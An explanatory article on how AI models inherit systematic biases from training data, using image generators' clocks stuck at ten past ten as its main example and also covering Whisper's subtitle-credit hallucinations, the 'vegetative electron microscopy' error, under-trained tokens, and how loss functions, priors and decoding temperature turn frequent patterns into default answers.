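# Why AI models inherit odd biases from their training data, from clocks stuck at ten past ten to favourite words and numbers

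## What an inherited bias is, with the clock as the example

Many image generators (AI models that produce a picture from a written request) draw clocks and watches at ten past ten whatever time the user asks for. Cazzaniga observed in *It's Always 10:10* (2026) that a request for a watch at a quarter to three will more often than not produce one at ten past ten. The usual explanation is that the models learn from photographs on the web, where a large share of watches show 10:10 because sellers set them to that time to look attractive. However, two of the 20 current generators that Cazzaniga tested in October 2026 drew every requested time correctly.

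The ten-past-ten default is an inherited bias, meaning a systematic error in a model's output that reflects a skew in its training data. "Bias" here has its broad statistical sense, which includes social stereotypes. For example, researchers reported in The Conversation that the image generator Midjourney returned only light-skinned people for the word "journalist". The term also covers favourite numbers, stock phrases and clocks stuck at one time. Clocks make a good first example because the angles of the two hands show objectively whether the picture is right.

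### Drawing, reading and coding a clock

When people say AI "can't do clocks", they may mean any of three tasks, and a model can fail at each for different reasons.

Reading a clock is the reverse of drawing one. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text, is given a picture of a clock and has to give the time. Alek Safar's ClockBench, covered in The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, tests this along with related skills, such as working out the time after the hands move by a given angle. Models from 2025 did badly on it.

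Coding a clock is a different task, in which a language model, working only in text, writes a small program that a web browser turns into a picture. The best-known example is AI World Clocks, a website by the artist Brian Moore. Moore told Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* (2026) that he got the idea after trying to make an image generator draw a particular time and repeatedly getting 10:10. His site uses language models instead. Every minute it shows a new clock from each model, at first nine of them and later twelve, according to the site text reproduced in waxpancake's *AI-Generated Analog Clocks*. Every model gets the same instruction, which is to write the HTML and CSS (the languages of web pages) for an analogue clock showing a stated time, with a moving second hand and a white background, and to return only the code. Each may use about 2,000 tokens, which are words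 or pieces of words.

The clocks often have numerals in the wrong places or outside the dial, and hands detached from the centre. But a bad clock on Moore's site is poor evidence about the ten-past-ten default, because the instruction gives the time and the model must convert it into angles and page positions without seeing the result. For 2:45, the minute hand belongs 270 degrees clockwise from the 12 and the hour hand at 82.5 degrees. An error in that arithmetic or in the layout code can put the hands anywhere. The limit on length matters too. Popular Science acknowledges that more computing power and a more specific prompt would give better clocks.

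### How the models learn

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. It does so with a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training consists of adjusting them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that the first stage of training tries to make as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

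Here $D$ is the collection of training texts, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a text, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to make each token that actually came next as probable as possible, over all the texts. Suppose a training text reads "the watch in the advert shows ten past ten", and the model gives the final "ten" a probability of 0.2. The logarithm of 0.2 is about −1.61. If an adjustment raises the probability to 0.6, the logarithm rises to −0.51 and the total improves. The total increases when the model's predictions match the text more closely, and the formula has no separate term for whether the text is true.

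Developers call this first and largest stage pre-training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical account of a family of open-source language models, describes pre-training on web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material, in sequences of about 8,000 tokens. About 10 trillion of the tokens are synthetic, meaning they were generated by a program or a model rather than collected from the world.

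Post-training is the later training that shapes how the pre-trained model behaves. It commonly begins with examples of instructions and good responses, on which the model again learns to predict the next token, but only in the response. The developer may then use human judgement. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes an older method in which people rank the model's answers and a second model learns to predict their rankings. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the language model produces answers and training adjusts it towards those that the second model scores highly. A newer method skips the second model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both methods are forms of preference tuning.

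The boundaries between stages are blurry. *K2-Horizon* has four "mid-training" stages between the two main ones. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, can be a step in post-training or something an outside user does years later. Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so a habit from pre-training can survive all the later stages.

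Image generators learn from pictures with captions, and most of them use a process called diffusion. The developer takes a training picture (in practice often a compressed version of it), adds random noise, and has the network estimate the noise from the spoiled picture and the caption. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, write the error for one picture as

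$$\ell_\theta(c) = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise that went in, $z_t$ the noisy picture, $t$ the step that fixes how much noise there is, $c$ the encoded caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate. Training makes this error small over millions of pictures. To produce a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, with the user's request in the place of the caption. A clock at the wrong time costs the network something during training only in so far as it makes the noise estimate worse; nothing in the formula reads the dial.

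Vision-language models usually combine a vision encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, with a language model, which takes in those numbers along with the words of the question. Developers train the combined model to predict the text paired with each picture, such as a caption or a question and its answer. The model can lower its error by using the picture or by learning which answers are common. If most watches in the training pictures show 10:10, then "10:10" is a good guess even without the picture. A model's prior for an answer is the probability it gives that answer before using the evidence in the current prompt or picture.

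### What the definition leaves out

Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025) write in *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI* that a bias must depart from the truth, do so systematically rather than at random, and favour some representations over others. An inherited bias must also be caused by the training data. Three other things can be mistaken for an inherited bias.

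The simplest kind of error is random. Suppose a user asks an image generator a hundred times for a clock showing 2:45 and gets 2:41, 2:52, 2:44, 2:49 and so on, some early and some late. The clocks are inaccurate, but the errors are not skewed toward any particular time.

A model that lacks an ability can make regular errors that don't come from a skew in the data. Güzelant and colleagues found that a model they were training sometimes got both angles right but assigned them to the wrong hands. For 2:45, that puts the short hand on the 9 and the long hand just before the 3, which reads as roughly 9:14. The wrong time changes with the time requested, so this error doesn't suggest that the training data has too many clocks at 9:14.

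A model can also accurately report a pattern that is real. If someone asks what time watches in advertisements usually show, "ten past ten" is the right answer. An image generator asked for a watch advertisement with no time specified is also right to draw 10:10, since a photographer would have done the same.

Requests for an ordinary wall clock, again with no time given, are harder to classify, because any single picture may reasonably show 10:10. A thousand pictures that all show it are wrong as a set, since a working clock spends as long at every other minute of the dial. Cazzaniga counted a dial as 10:10 if the minute hand stood between 6 and 14 minutes past and the hour hand was near the 10. A clock photographed at a random moment would meet that test about once in 80 times (9 minutes out of 720), but roughly three-quarters of the dials drawn by the current generators did.

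Bias and inability can also combine. In a pilot run, Cazzaniga found six images in which the generator had written the requested time on the dial as text, for instance in the date window, but left the hands at 10:10. The generator had evidently processed the requested time. Cazzaniga tentatively suggests that these models are weak at turning a described time into hand positions and have a strong prior for one pose. On this reading, a generator that cannot place the hands as asked puts them where they usually were in the training photographs. The experiment could not confirm this, but the mechanism would explain why the default might weaken as generators get better at drawing.

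### Three conditions for calling an error inherited

An error is an inherited bias if it is systematic, tends towards what is common in the training data, and changes when the data change.

Showing that an error is systematic takes many requests for several different times. Cazzaniga asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, which are far from 10:10 and from one another, and rotated their order so that a clock's place in the picture could not explain the result. Güzelant and colleagues used all 48 quarter-hours on the dial, each in 20 versions of the prompt. In both studies the wrong answers clustered at 10:10, which leaves little doubt that the error is systematic.

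Testing whether training data explains the direction of the error requires a prediction that rival explanations don't make. Harris gives one in *Why are AI-generated images of clocks always set to 10 past 10?* (2025). Harris, who photographs watches, noticed that Adobe's generator Firefly set watches to 10:10 much more often than it did clocks. Training photographs would explain this difference, because most pictures of watches are product shots, whereas clocks appear in the background of weddings and street scenes, showing whatever time it was. The trial was informal and had no counts, so it would be worth repeating properly.

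An image model's systematic error can match what its training pictures would predict and still come mostly from another source. Sheng and colleagues asked DALL-E 3, then the image generator in ChatGPT, for "A dairy farm" a hundred times and got cows on pasture every time. For "A pig farm", 99% of the pictures showed pigs outdoors. Most farm animals in industrialised countries live inside. Other researchers had already predicted pastoral pictures, reasoning that public image collections favour outdoor scenes. But ChatGPT's language model, GPT-4, was rewriting short requests before DALL-E 3 received them, and adding lush grass and blue skies. When Sheng and colleagues blocked the rewriting, 60% of the dairy pictures showed cows indoors, and 96% of the pig pictures showed pigs indoors, so most of the error had come from the rewriting step and not from the photographs. (GPT-4 may have learned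 to add meadows from its own training text, or OpenAI's instructions may have encouraged it; it is unclear from the study which.) The finding concerns an older product. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* points out that OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 as ChatGPT's default in 2025.

The same worry applies to clocks, because Cazzaniga reached the generators through commercial platforms and could not see what those platforms did to the prompts. Hidden rewriting probably doesn't fully explain the ten-past-ten default, since Güzelant and colleagues also found it in versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux.1, which researchers can run on their own machines. Still, Cazzaniga says it is a plausible hypothesis that the default comes from the training data, but that the study did not test it.

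To test whether the clock bias comes from the data, researchers would have to train the same model twice, on collections that differ only in the times their clocks show, and compare the results. They rarely do this. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied human-like errors of judgement in language models. They dismissed pre-training one model on different corpora as "costly and unrealistic". Instead, they took two pre-trained models, fine-tuned each on both models' instruction data, and scored the results on 32 biases. Models with the same pre-training resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. This suggests that the biases come mostly from pre-training, but the two models differed in design as well as in data, so the result does not show that the data was responsible.

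Changing only the fine-tuning data is much cheaper, but the results are mixed. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) reports that the direction of gender bias in Bengali language models often changed with the fine-tuning dataset, but in some models it stayed the same. A bias that doesn't change may come from the pre-training data or from something other than data. Each stage of training also builds on the last, so a single run cannot separate what the latest stage added from what was there before. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) therefore compares five sequences of post-training.

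Güzelant and colleagues came closest to testing whether the clock bias is inherited. They rendered clocks across the full 12-hour cycle, restyled them as photographs, and used them to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 2.1. The share of generated clocks with both hands within 6 degrees of the requested time rose from below 1% to between 63% and 78%, depending on who or what read the dials. This fits the idea that the bias comes from the training data, but the improvement could also have come from changes to the method. The new model received the hand angles as separate numerical inputs, learned during training which part of the picture each one governed, and had an extra penalty for swapping the hands. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune one model twice by the same method, once on clocks with times spread evenly round the dial and once on clocks set mostly to 10:10.

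## How web data come to misrepresent the world

Training data can bias a model even when every item is accurate. The watches in adverts, for example, really did show 10:10 when the photographer took the picture.

### From the studio to the training set

Watch advertisers usually set the hands to 8:20 in the 1920s and 1930s. According to the Watch Collectors Club's *Why 10:10?* (2026), Hamilton changed to 10:10 in 1926, Rolex in the 1940s and Timex, for one model, in 1953, and the rest of the industry had followed by the 1960s. The piece notes that these brand dates all come from one 2008 New York Times article.

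A popular explanation for the change is that the hands at 10:10 look like a smile. Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches*. In their main experiment, 46 people looked at photographs of 20 watches, each shown at 10:10, 11:30 and 8:20, and rated their pleasure on a five-step scale of cartoon figures and their likelihood of buying from −10 to +10. The watches gave more pleasure at 10:10 than at the other two times, although nobody noticed that the pictures used only three settings. The effect on buying was weaker. People were more likely to say they would buy at 10:10 than at 11:30, but the difference between 10:10 and 8:20 narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and on average they leaned against buying any of the watches. In a second experiment, 23 people rated 10:10 as strongly resembling a smiling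 face and 8:20 a sad one.

This test doesn't rule out the smile explanation, but there are others. People saw 8:20 as a frown, yet it gave them no less pleasure than the neutral 11:30. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been matching faces to dials, because the cartoon figures on the pleasure scale also smile and frown. They add that people may like lines that point upwards, or a setting they have seen many times. The Watch Collectors Club quotes Timex's design director, Giorgio Galli, as saying that he chooses 10:10 because it gives the best view of the whole dial. Scientific American's *Perfectly Timed Advertising* points out that hands at 9:15 or 2:45 would cover even less of the logo, so keeping it clear was probably not advertisers' only aim.

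For training data, the number of photographs that show the pose matters more than the reason for it, but there is little evidence on that number. Karim and colleagues describe 10:10 as the common setting in adverts but give no percentage. Scientific American reports that a web search for watch images returns 10:10 on almost every watch. The Naked Watchmaker's *Happy Hour* found it on 97 of Amazon's 100 bestselling men's dress watches, though that count covers only one category in one shop, on an unstated date.

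The photograph next goes onto a product page, with a line of text such as "Seiko men's automatic watch, steel bracelet". The seller has no reason to mention the time. Dataset builders then collect the page. Schuhmann and colleagues built LAION-5B, a collection of several billion picture links released in 2022, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used the description attached to each picture in the page's code as its caption, and kept the pair if CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text match, scored it highly enough. The Seiko caption can easily pass this filter because it describes the picture. The pair gives a model evidence that watches look like this, but none about which words go with which hand positions.

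Copies make the skew worse. A manufacturer may send the same photograph to dozens of retailers, who each put it on their own page. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster et al., 2023) estimated that about 700 million pictures in the English part of LAION-5B, roughly 30%, were duplicates. Developers often remove duplicates before training, but this doesn't remove photographs of different watches in the same pose.

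A small calculation shows how much a minority of adverts can do. Let $s$ be the share of clock and watch pictures that are product shots, $p$ the share of product shots at 10:10, and $q$ the share of all other pictures that happen to show it. The share of the whole collection at 10:10 is then

$$P(10{:}10) = s\,p + (1-s)\,q$$

The Amazon list gives a $p$ of 0.97, and $q$ is 1/80, the rate at which a clock photographed at a random moment would meet Cazzaniga's test for 10:10. If only a tenth of the pictures are product shots ($s = 0.1$), about 11% of all the pictures show 10:10, nearly nine times the rate for real clocks. If each product shot appears five times and every other picture once, product shots make up 36% of the collection, and the share at 10:10 rises to about 35%. The value of $s$ and the number of copies are invented, so these results are only illustrations.

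### Counting the clocks

Nobody appears to have published a count of the times shown on clocks in a web-scale image dataset. Güzelant and colleagues counted the times in AI-generated pictures, but those pictures may be more or less skewed than the ones the models learned from.

Yang, Xie and Zisserman (2021), in *It's About Time*, came close to producing such a count. To test a clock-reading system, they hand-labelled the time on 1,911 clock pictures from COCO and about 1,300 from Open Images, two collections used to train and test vision systems. They did not report how often each time occurred, but anyone with their labels could work it out. Both collections consist mostly of photographs shared on Flickr, so the result would be weak evidence about product pages.

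The best evidence that web pictures of clocks show 10:10 too often comes from researchers who had to remove some of them. For *It's Time to Get It Right*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) assembled TickTockVQA, a dataset of 12,483 real pictures of clocks. Two of their seven sources were collections of captioned web pictures, in which they searched the captions for words such as "clock" and "watch". They found that 10:10 and similar times were over-represented, attributed this to stock photographs and product adverts, and kept only some of those pictures. They do not report how many they discarded, so the size of the original excess is unknown.

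Even after this thinning, 1,759 pictures showed an hour of 10 and only 754 an hour of 6, whereas an equal spread would put about 1,040 in each hour. A map of every hour and minute still showed a visible cluster around 10:10. The other web pictures may be more uneven than the full set, because 1,244 of the 12,483 come from *The Clock*, a 24-hour film montage whose on-screen clocks follow the real time of day. Those 1,244 should be spread fairly evenly round the dial.

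Choi and colleagues also found hours 11 and 12 slightly over-represented. They attributed this to 10:10 as well, but a watch at 10:10 adds only to the count for hour 10. Daylight may be part of the reason. *What Time Tells Us?* (2025), a study of whether models can tell the time of day from a photograph, combined two large photo collections and found far more pictures from the day than from the night. If people take most of their photographs around the middle of the day, clocks in the background will tend to show those hours, regardless of advertising. The minutes in TickTockVQA are uneven too, with extra pictures at 0, 10, 15, 30 and 45 minutes past the hour.

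### What people leave out

Photographers and writers choose what to record, so how often something appears in photos or text can differ from how often it happens. This gap is called reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme described it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), when researchers hoped to build stores of common-sense knowledge by counting statements in text.

In a set of word counts from about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurred about 2.8 million times and "blinked" about 390,000 times. A program that used these counts to estimate how often things happen would estimate that murder is seven times as common as blinking. "Inhaled" occurred almost six times as often as "exhaled", though everyone does the two equally often. Some of that gap must come from phrases such as "inhaled steroids", which is another reason not to treat word counts as counts of events.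 People write down what readers would not already assume, so they seldom mention that someone blinked.

A language model does more than count, so it doesn't necessarily repeat these errors exactly. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that pre-trained models were better than raw counts at judging the plausibility of common actions that people rarely mention. But the models also overestimated the plausibility of very rare actions, which made that part of the bias worse.

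Photographs of clocks show reporting bias in two ways. Sellers publish pictures with the hands at ten past ten far more often than that time occurs in a day, and they leave the time out of the caption because anyone can see it. More pictures of the same kind would not help with either problem.

### Common and rare concepts

Some things are scarce in web data even though no one had a reason to leave them out. The web has far more pictures of dogs than of any one species of beetle. In most large collections, a few concepts account for a large share of the examples, and many more appear only a handful of times.

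Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues measured what this does to a model in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). They counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in the pre-training data of models that combine pictures and text. They then compared the counts with how well the models handled each concept without further training on the task, which researchers call zero-shot performance. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

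$$A(f) \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

Here $f$ is the number of training examples containing the concept, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. If $b$ is 6 percentage points, going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds 6 points and requires 900 new pictures. The next 6 points require 9,000 more, and the 6 after that require another 90,000. Concepts that never occurred in the pre-training data scored significantly lower on average than those that did.

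This is a correlation, and frequent concepts might also be easier. The researchers tried to rule out one version of that objection by controlling for how closely the test pictures resembled the training pictures, and the trend remained. But they compared existing models and did not vary the frequency of one concept while holding everything else fixed.

Clocks are common in web pictures, but a clock at 2:45 with a caption that gives the time is rare, so it isn't obvious how the formula applies. Two later studies looked at such combinations and reached different conclusions. Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP models on pairs of objects that never appeared together in the training data. The researchers could predict the models' performance from how often each object had appeared separately,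 so the models seemed able to combine familiar objects in new ways.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the pairing itself matters. They measured how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The value is zero if the words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative if less often. CLIP's accuracy on synthetic pictures of paired concepts was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest values than for the 5% with the highest. The two studies are compatible if models can recombine familiar concepts but do it less well when the combination is unusual. Both dealt with objects rather than the angles of clock hands, which are harder to count because almost no caption names them.

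### Text that belongs to something else

The captions discussed so far are incomplete but true. Web data also contain text unrelated to the picture or sound it accompanies, and a model can learn to associate the two anyway.

A clear case is Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the web (Radford et al., *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). The researchers cut the audio into 30-second pieces and paired each piece with the part of the transcript from the same stretch of time. They included some pieces with no speech so that the model would learn to recognise silence.

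Many transcripts on the web are subtitle files, and the people who make them often add a credit where nobody is talking, usually at the end. Some silent stretches of audio are therefore paired with the text "Subtitles by the Amara.org community" (Amara is a website for volunteer subtitling), and some German ones with a credit to the broadcaster ZDF. Users have reported that the speech-recognition model Whisper produces these same lines when given silence. It also produces "Thanks for watching", though a video's presenter may well have said those words aloud just before the sound faded.

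Outsiders cannot inspect Whisper's training data, so this account is an inference. It is a strong one because people type credits to subtitling groups into subtitle files but almost never say them aloud. A general tendency to invent speech would not explain why Whisper produces these credits in particular.

Barański and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, gave the model recordings of sounds other than speech. The same few phrases recurred often enough for the researchers to compile a list and delete them from transcripts automatically. Text invented during pauses can do more harm than a stray credit, which is easy to spot. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) reported in *Careless Whisper* that the model invented whole phrases or sentences for about 1% of the recordings they tested. The problem was more common for speakers with longer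 pauses, including people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

### A misreading that became a term

Published papers have mentioned "vegetative electron microscopy", a scientific technique that does not exist. Snoswell and colleagues traced the phrase's history in an article for The Conversation (2025). It apparently came from scans of 1950s papers printed in two columns. In one paper, "vegetative" was in the left column beside "electron microscopy" in the right, and the software that converted the scan into text read straight across both columns.

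Decades later, the phrase appeared in English abstracts of papers by Iranian scientists. A translation error probably caused this, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. By the time of the article, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. One had been the subject of a disputed retraction, and another had been corrected.

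To find out when language models had picked it up, Snoswell and colleagues gave several models passages from the original papers and let them continue. GPT-3 completed the text with the false term, whereas the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error was still present in later systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. They could not confirm this, because the archive is too large for most researchers to search and companies rarely disclose exactly what they train on. (Some developers of open models do provide tools for searching the training text.)

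Twenty-two papers are a tiny share of the web, but a model can learn a phrase from so few because it learns what tends to follow a particular run of words. Very few texts contain the words that lead up to "vegetative electron microscopy", so a handful of copies can supply most of the examples. The phrase can also spread through models' own suggestions. When a scientist accepts a model's wording and publishes the phrase again, the next crawl collects one more apparently respectable source for it. The ten-past-ten pose cannot easily spread in this way.

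### Strings with almost no examples

The opposite problem arises when a string is in a model's vocabulary but hardly ever appears in its training data. Researchers call such strings under-trained tokens.

Some vocabularies contain tokens that the model never learned to interpret, because developers usually fix the vocabulary before they train the model. A separate program, the tokeniser, goes through a sample of text and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, until it has a list of the desired size. Common words become single tokens, and so does any odd string that the sample happens to repeat thousands of times. The developer then trains the model on a different or more carefully filtered collection. If the odd string is missing from that collection, its token stays in the vocabulary, but the model has no examples from which to learn what it means.

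Rumbelow and Watkins made the problem widely known in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). While examining the lists of numbers that GPT models use to represent tokens, they found a group of strange strings near the centre of the whole set. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front. When they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat it, the model answered "distribute". Other strings in the group led to evasions or insults.

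SolidGoldMagikarp was the username of a Reddit member who posted constantly in a forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. The usual explanation is that these threads were in the text used to build the tokeniser, which made the name frequent enough to become a token, but were mostly left out of the text used to train the model. OpenAI has not published enough about its data to confirm this.

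*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a way to find such tokens automatically. The method relies on a side effect of next-token training. Whenever training raises the score of the token that came next, it lowers the scores of all the others. A token that never comes next only has its score lowered. The output vectors of unused tokens (the lists of numbers the model uses to score them) therefore drift in much the same direction and end up similar.

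Land and Bartolo start from some tokens that they know the model never saw, such as reserved entries in the vocabulary, and take the average $\bar{u}$ of their output vectors. For every other token $i$, with output vector $u_i$, they calculate the distance

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot \bar{u}}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert \bar{u} \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 for a vector pointing in the same direction as the average and 1 for a vector at right angles to it. The researchers suspect that the tokens with the smallest distances are under-trained. For some model designs, a different measure works better, such as the length of the token's input vector. The researchers then ask the model to repeat each suspected token, and count it as under-trained if the model gives the right token almost no probability. They found such tokens in a wide range of models, typically making up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

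Newer models also have strings they cannot reliably repeat. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, listed examples from the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, including "Nameeee" and "EDMFunc". Many of the others were fragments of Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, probably because a computer program wrote most of the Cebuano Wikipedia, producing millions of short articles from a few templates. Those articles would make certain word fragments very common in the text used to build a tokeniser, even if the developer later filtered most of the repetitive text out of the model's training data.

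An under-trained token can cause a systematic error that comes from the data, but this is not an inherited bias in the way the clock error is, because "distribute" does not usually follow a request to repeat a username.

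## How training turns a frequent pattern into a default answer

A model trained on too many pictures of clocks at ten past ten could still, in principle, get all other times right. Its accuracy on those times depends on what training rewards and on how software turns the model's probabilities into an answer.

### Matching the frequencies in the data

Instead of maximising the probability of the training text, developers usually minimise an equivalent quantity called the cross-entropy loss. The same loss applies when a vision-language model answers in text. For an input $x$, such as a picture of a clock with the question "What time is it?", the average loss is

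$$L = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log q(y \mid x)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the share of training examples with that input in which the answer was $y$, and $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. Adding and subtracting $\log p$ splits the loss into two parts:

$$L = -\sum_y p \log p \;+\; \sum_y p \log \frac{p}{q}$$

The first sum is the entropy of the training answers, which the model cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the data. It can't be negative, because it equals $-\sum p \log (q/p)$, and since $\log z \le z - 1$ for any positive $z$, $\sum p \log (q/p) \le \sum (q - p) = 0$. The divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p$ for every answer. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each answer the same probability as its frequency in the training data for that input. *The Probabilistic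 Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) derives the same result for whole texts.

Suppose the answer was 10:10 in 60% of the training examples with a certain input, and some other time in the rest. If the model gives 10:10 a probability of 0.6, its average loss is 0.673 (using natural logarithms and treating "some other time" as one answer). The loss rises to 0.693 at a probability of 0.5 and to 0.984 at 0.9, so training penalises the model for being more certain than the data justify.

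Real models don't reach the exact minimum, but after pre-training they are often well calibrated, so answers they give a probability of 60% are right about 60% of the time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a model's probabilities for a group of answers were all too low, scaling them up would reduce the loss, so training tends to remove such errors. They also show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

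Suppose the input contains no information about the answer, perhaps because the dial is only a few pixels wide. The model cannot distinguish such pictures, so it must assign the same set of probabilities to the possible answers every time. Its best choice is to match each answer's overall frequency in the training data, which researchers call the optimal constant solution.

In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that small networks first learned how common each answer was and gave much the same output for every input. The networks learned to tell the inputs apart only later in training. People who learned a similar task over three days also relied on the frequencies early on.

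In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text classifiers on eight datasets, then tested the fully trained networks on unfamiliar inputs, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs. The less the inputs resembled the training data, the closer the predictions came to the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that minimises average training loss when the input is ignored. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on constants stored in the network, and those constants alone gave roughly the training frequencies.

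Networks don't always fall back this way. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including pictures deliberately altered to fool the network. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that networks with no limit on the size of their outputs can produce wildly wrong values instead. It adds that a plausible average may be more dangerous, because it arouses less suspicion. For example, a watch at 10:10 looks normal unless somebody checks it against the requested time.

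When a model can't work out the answer from the input, giving the most common answer is the best it can do on data like its training data. If half the clocks in a collection show 10:10, a model that can't see the hands will be right half the time by always answering 10:10, and no other fixed answer does as well. On clocks photographed at random moments, the same model would be right only once in 720 times, because 10:10 is no more common there than any other time.

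Image generators minimise a squared error instead of cross-entropy, but the result is similar. A generator that reached the minimum would produce pictures for each caption in the same proportions as the training data. If most training pictures captioned "a steel watch" show 10:10, most of the generator's pictures for that caption would too.

### Weighing a picture against the prior

A model usually has some evidence about the time, and Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine it with the prior. If $e$ is what the model can extract from a picture, then

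$$\frac{P(10{:}10 \mid e)}{P(2{:}35 \mid e)} = \frac{P(10{:}10)}{P(2{:}35)} \times \frac{P(e \mid 10{:}10)}{P(e \mid 2{:}35)}$$

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds. The second is how likely the evidence would be if the clock showed one time, divided by how likely it would be if the clock showed the other.

A twelve-hour dial has 720 times, counting whole minutes. If 10:10 has a prior probability of one half and the other 719 times share the rest equally, the prior odds in favour of 10:10 over 2:35 are 719 to 1. If the model is then shown a clock reading 2:35, and the visual evidence favours 2:35 over 10:10 by 100 to 1, the odds fall to 719/100, which still favours 10:10 by about 7 to 1.

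With a flat prior, all 720 times are equally probable, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. The same evidence then puts 2:35 ahead by 100 to 1, which reverses the answer from the other prior.

A prior of one half is only an illustration, but a much smaller one can have the same effect. If the evidence favours the correct time over 10:10 by 100 to 1, 10:10 is still the more probable answer as long as its prior is above about 12%. Güzelant and colleagues asked image generators for clocks showing various times and found 10:10 on 26.2% of those drawn by Flux.1 and 48.0% of those drawn by its successor, Flux.2. Nobody has measured the prior of a model that reads clocks rather than drawing them, but if it were in that range, 10:10 would still be favoured by between 2.6 and 6.6 to 1.

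A sharp picture should favour the right time by far more than the 100 to 1 assumed in this example, because the hands at 2:35 and 10:10 point in very different directions. If the picture favoured 2:35 by 100,000 to 1, that time would be ahead by about 139 to 1 even with a prior of one half for 10:10. A strong prior can therefore explain wrong answers about clear pictures only if the model extracts little information about the hands.

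Training pushes a model towards the frequency of each answer among training pictures that look the same to it. That frequency already reflects the prior, so the model doesn't need to carry out the multiplication.

### How a majority becomes the only answer

A model produces probabilities for possible answers, and software then selects one. This step, called decoding, can make the bias much larger.

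The simplest way to choose a model's answer is to always take the most likely one. If 10:10 appears in 60% of the training data and another time in 40%, and the model gives them those same probabilities in every case, it will answer 10:10 every time.

*What Time Tells Us* found a similar effect in two earlier systems that guessed the time of day from a photograph. Their training sets contained few pictures taken between 1 and 5 a.m., and the systems almost never guessed those hours.

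The alternative is to draw an answer at random according to the probabilities. Developers often adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, $T$:

$$q_T(y) = \frac{q(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} q(y')^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are, so a model with a 60/40 split produces the two answers in that proportion. At 0.5, each probability is squared, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Squaring 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.36 and 0.16, and 0.36 is about 69% of their sum, so the split becomes 69/31. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 100%.

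Raising the temperature above 1 makes the split more even, but it is a poor way to remove the bias. In tests reported in *B-score* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o favoured 7 when it had to pick a digit. At a temperature of 0 it always gave its most likely answer, and at 1.5 it still picked 7 about 40% of the time. If the other nine digits were equally likely, the formula implies that the model's own probability for 7 was about 62%. High temperatures also even out the odds in every other choice the model makes, which can make its answers worse.

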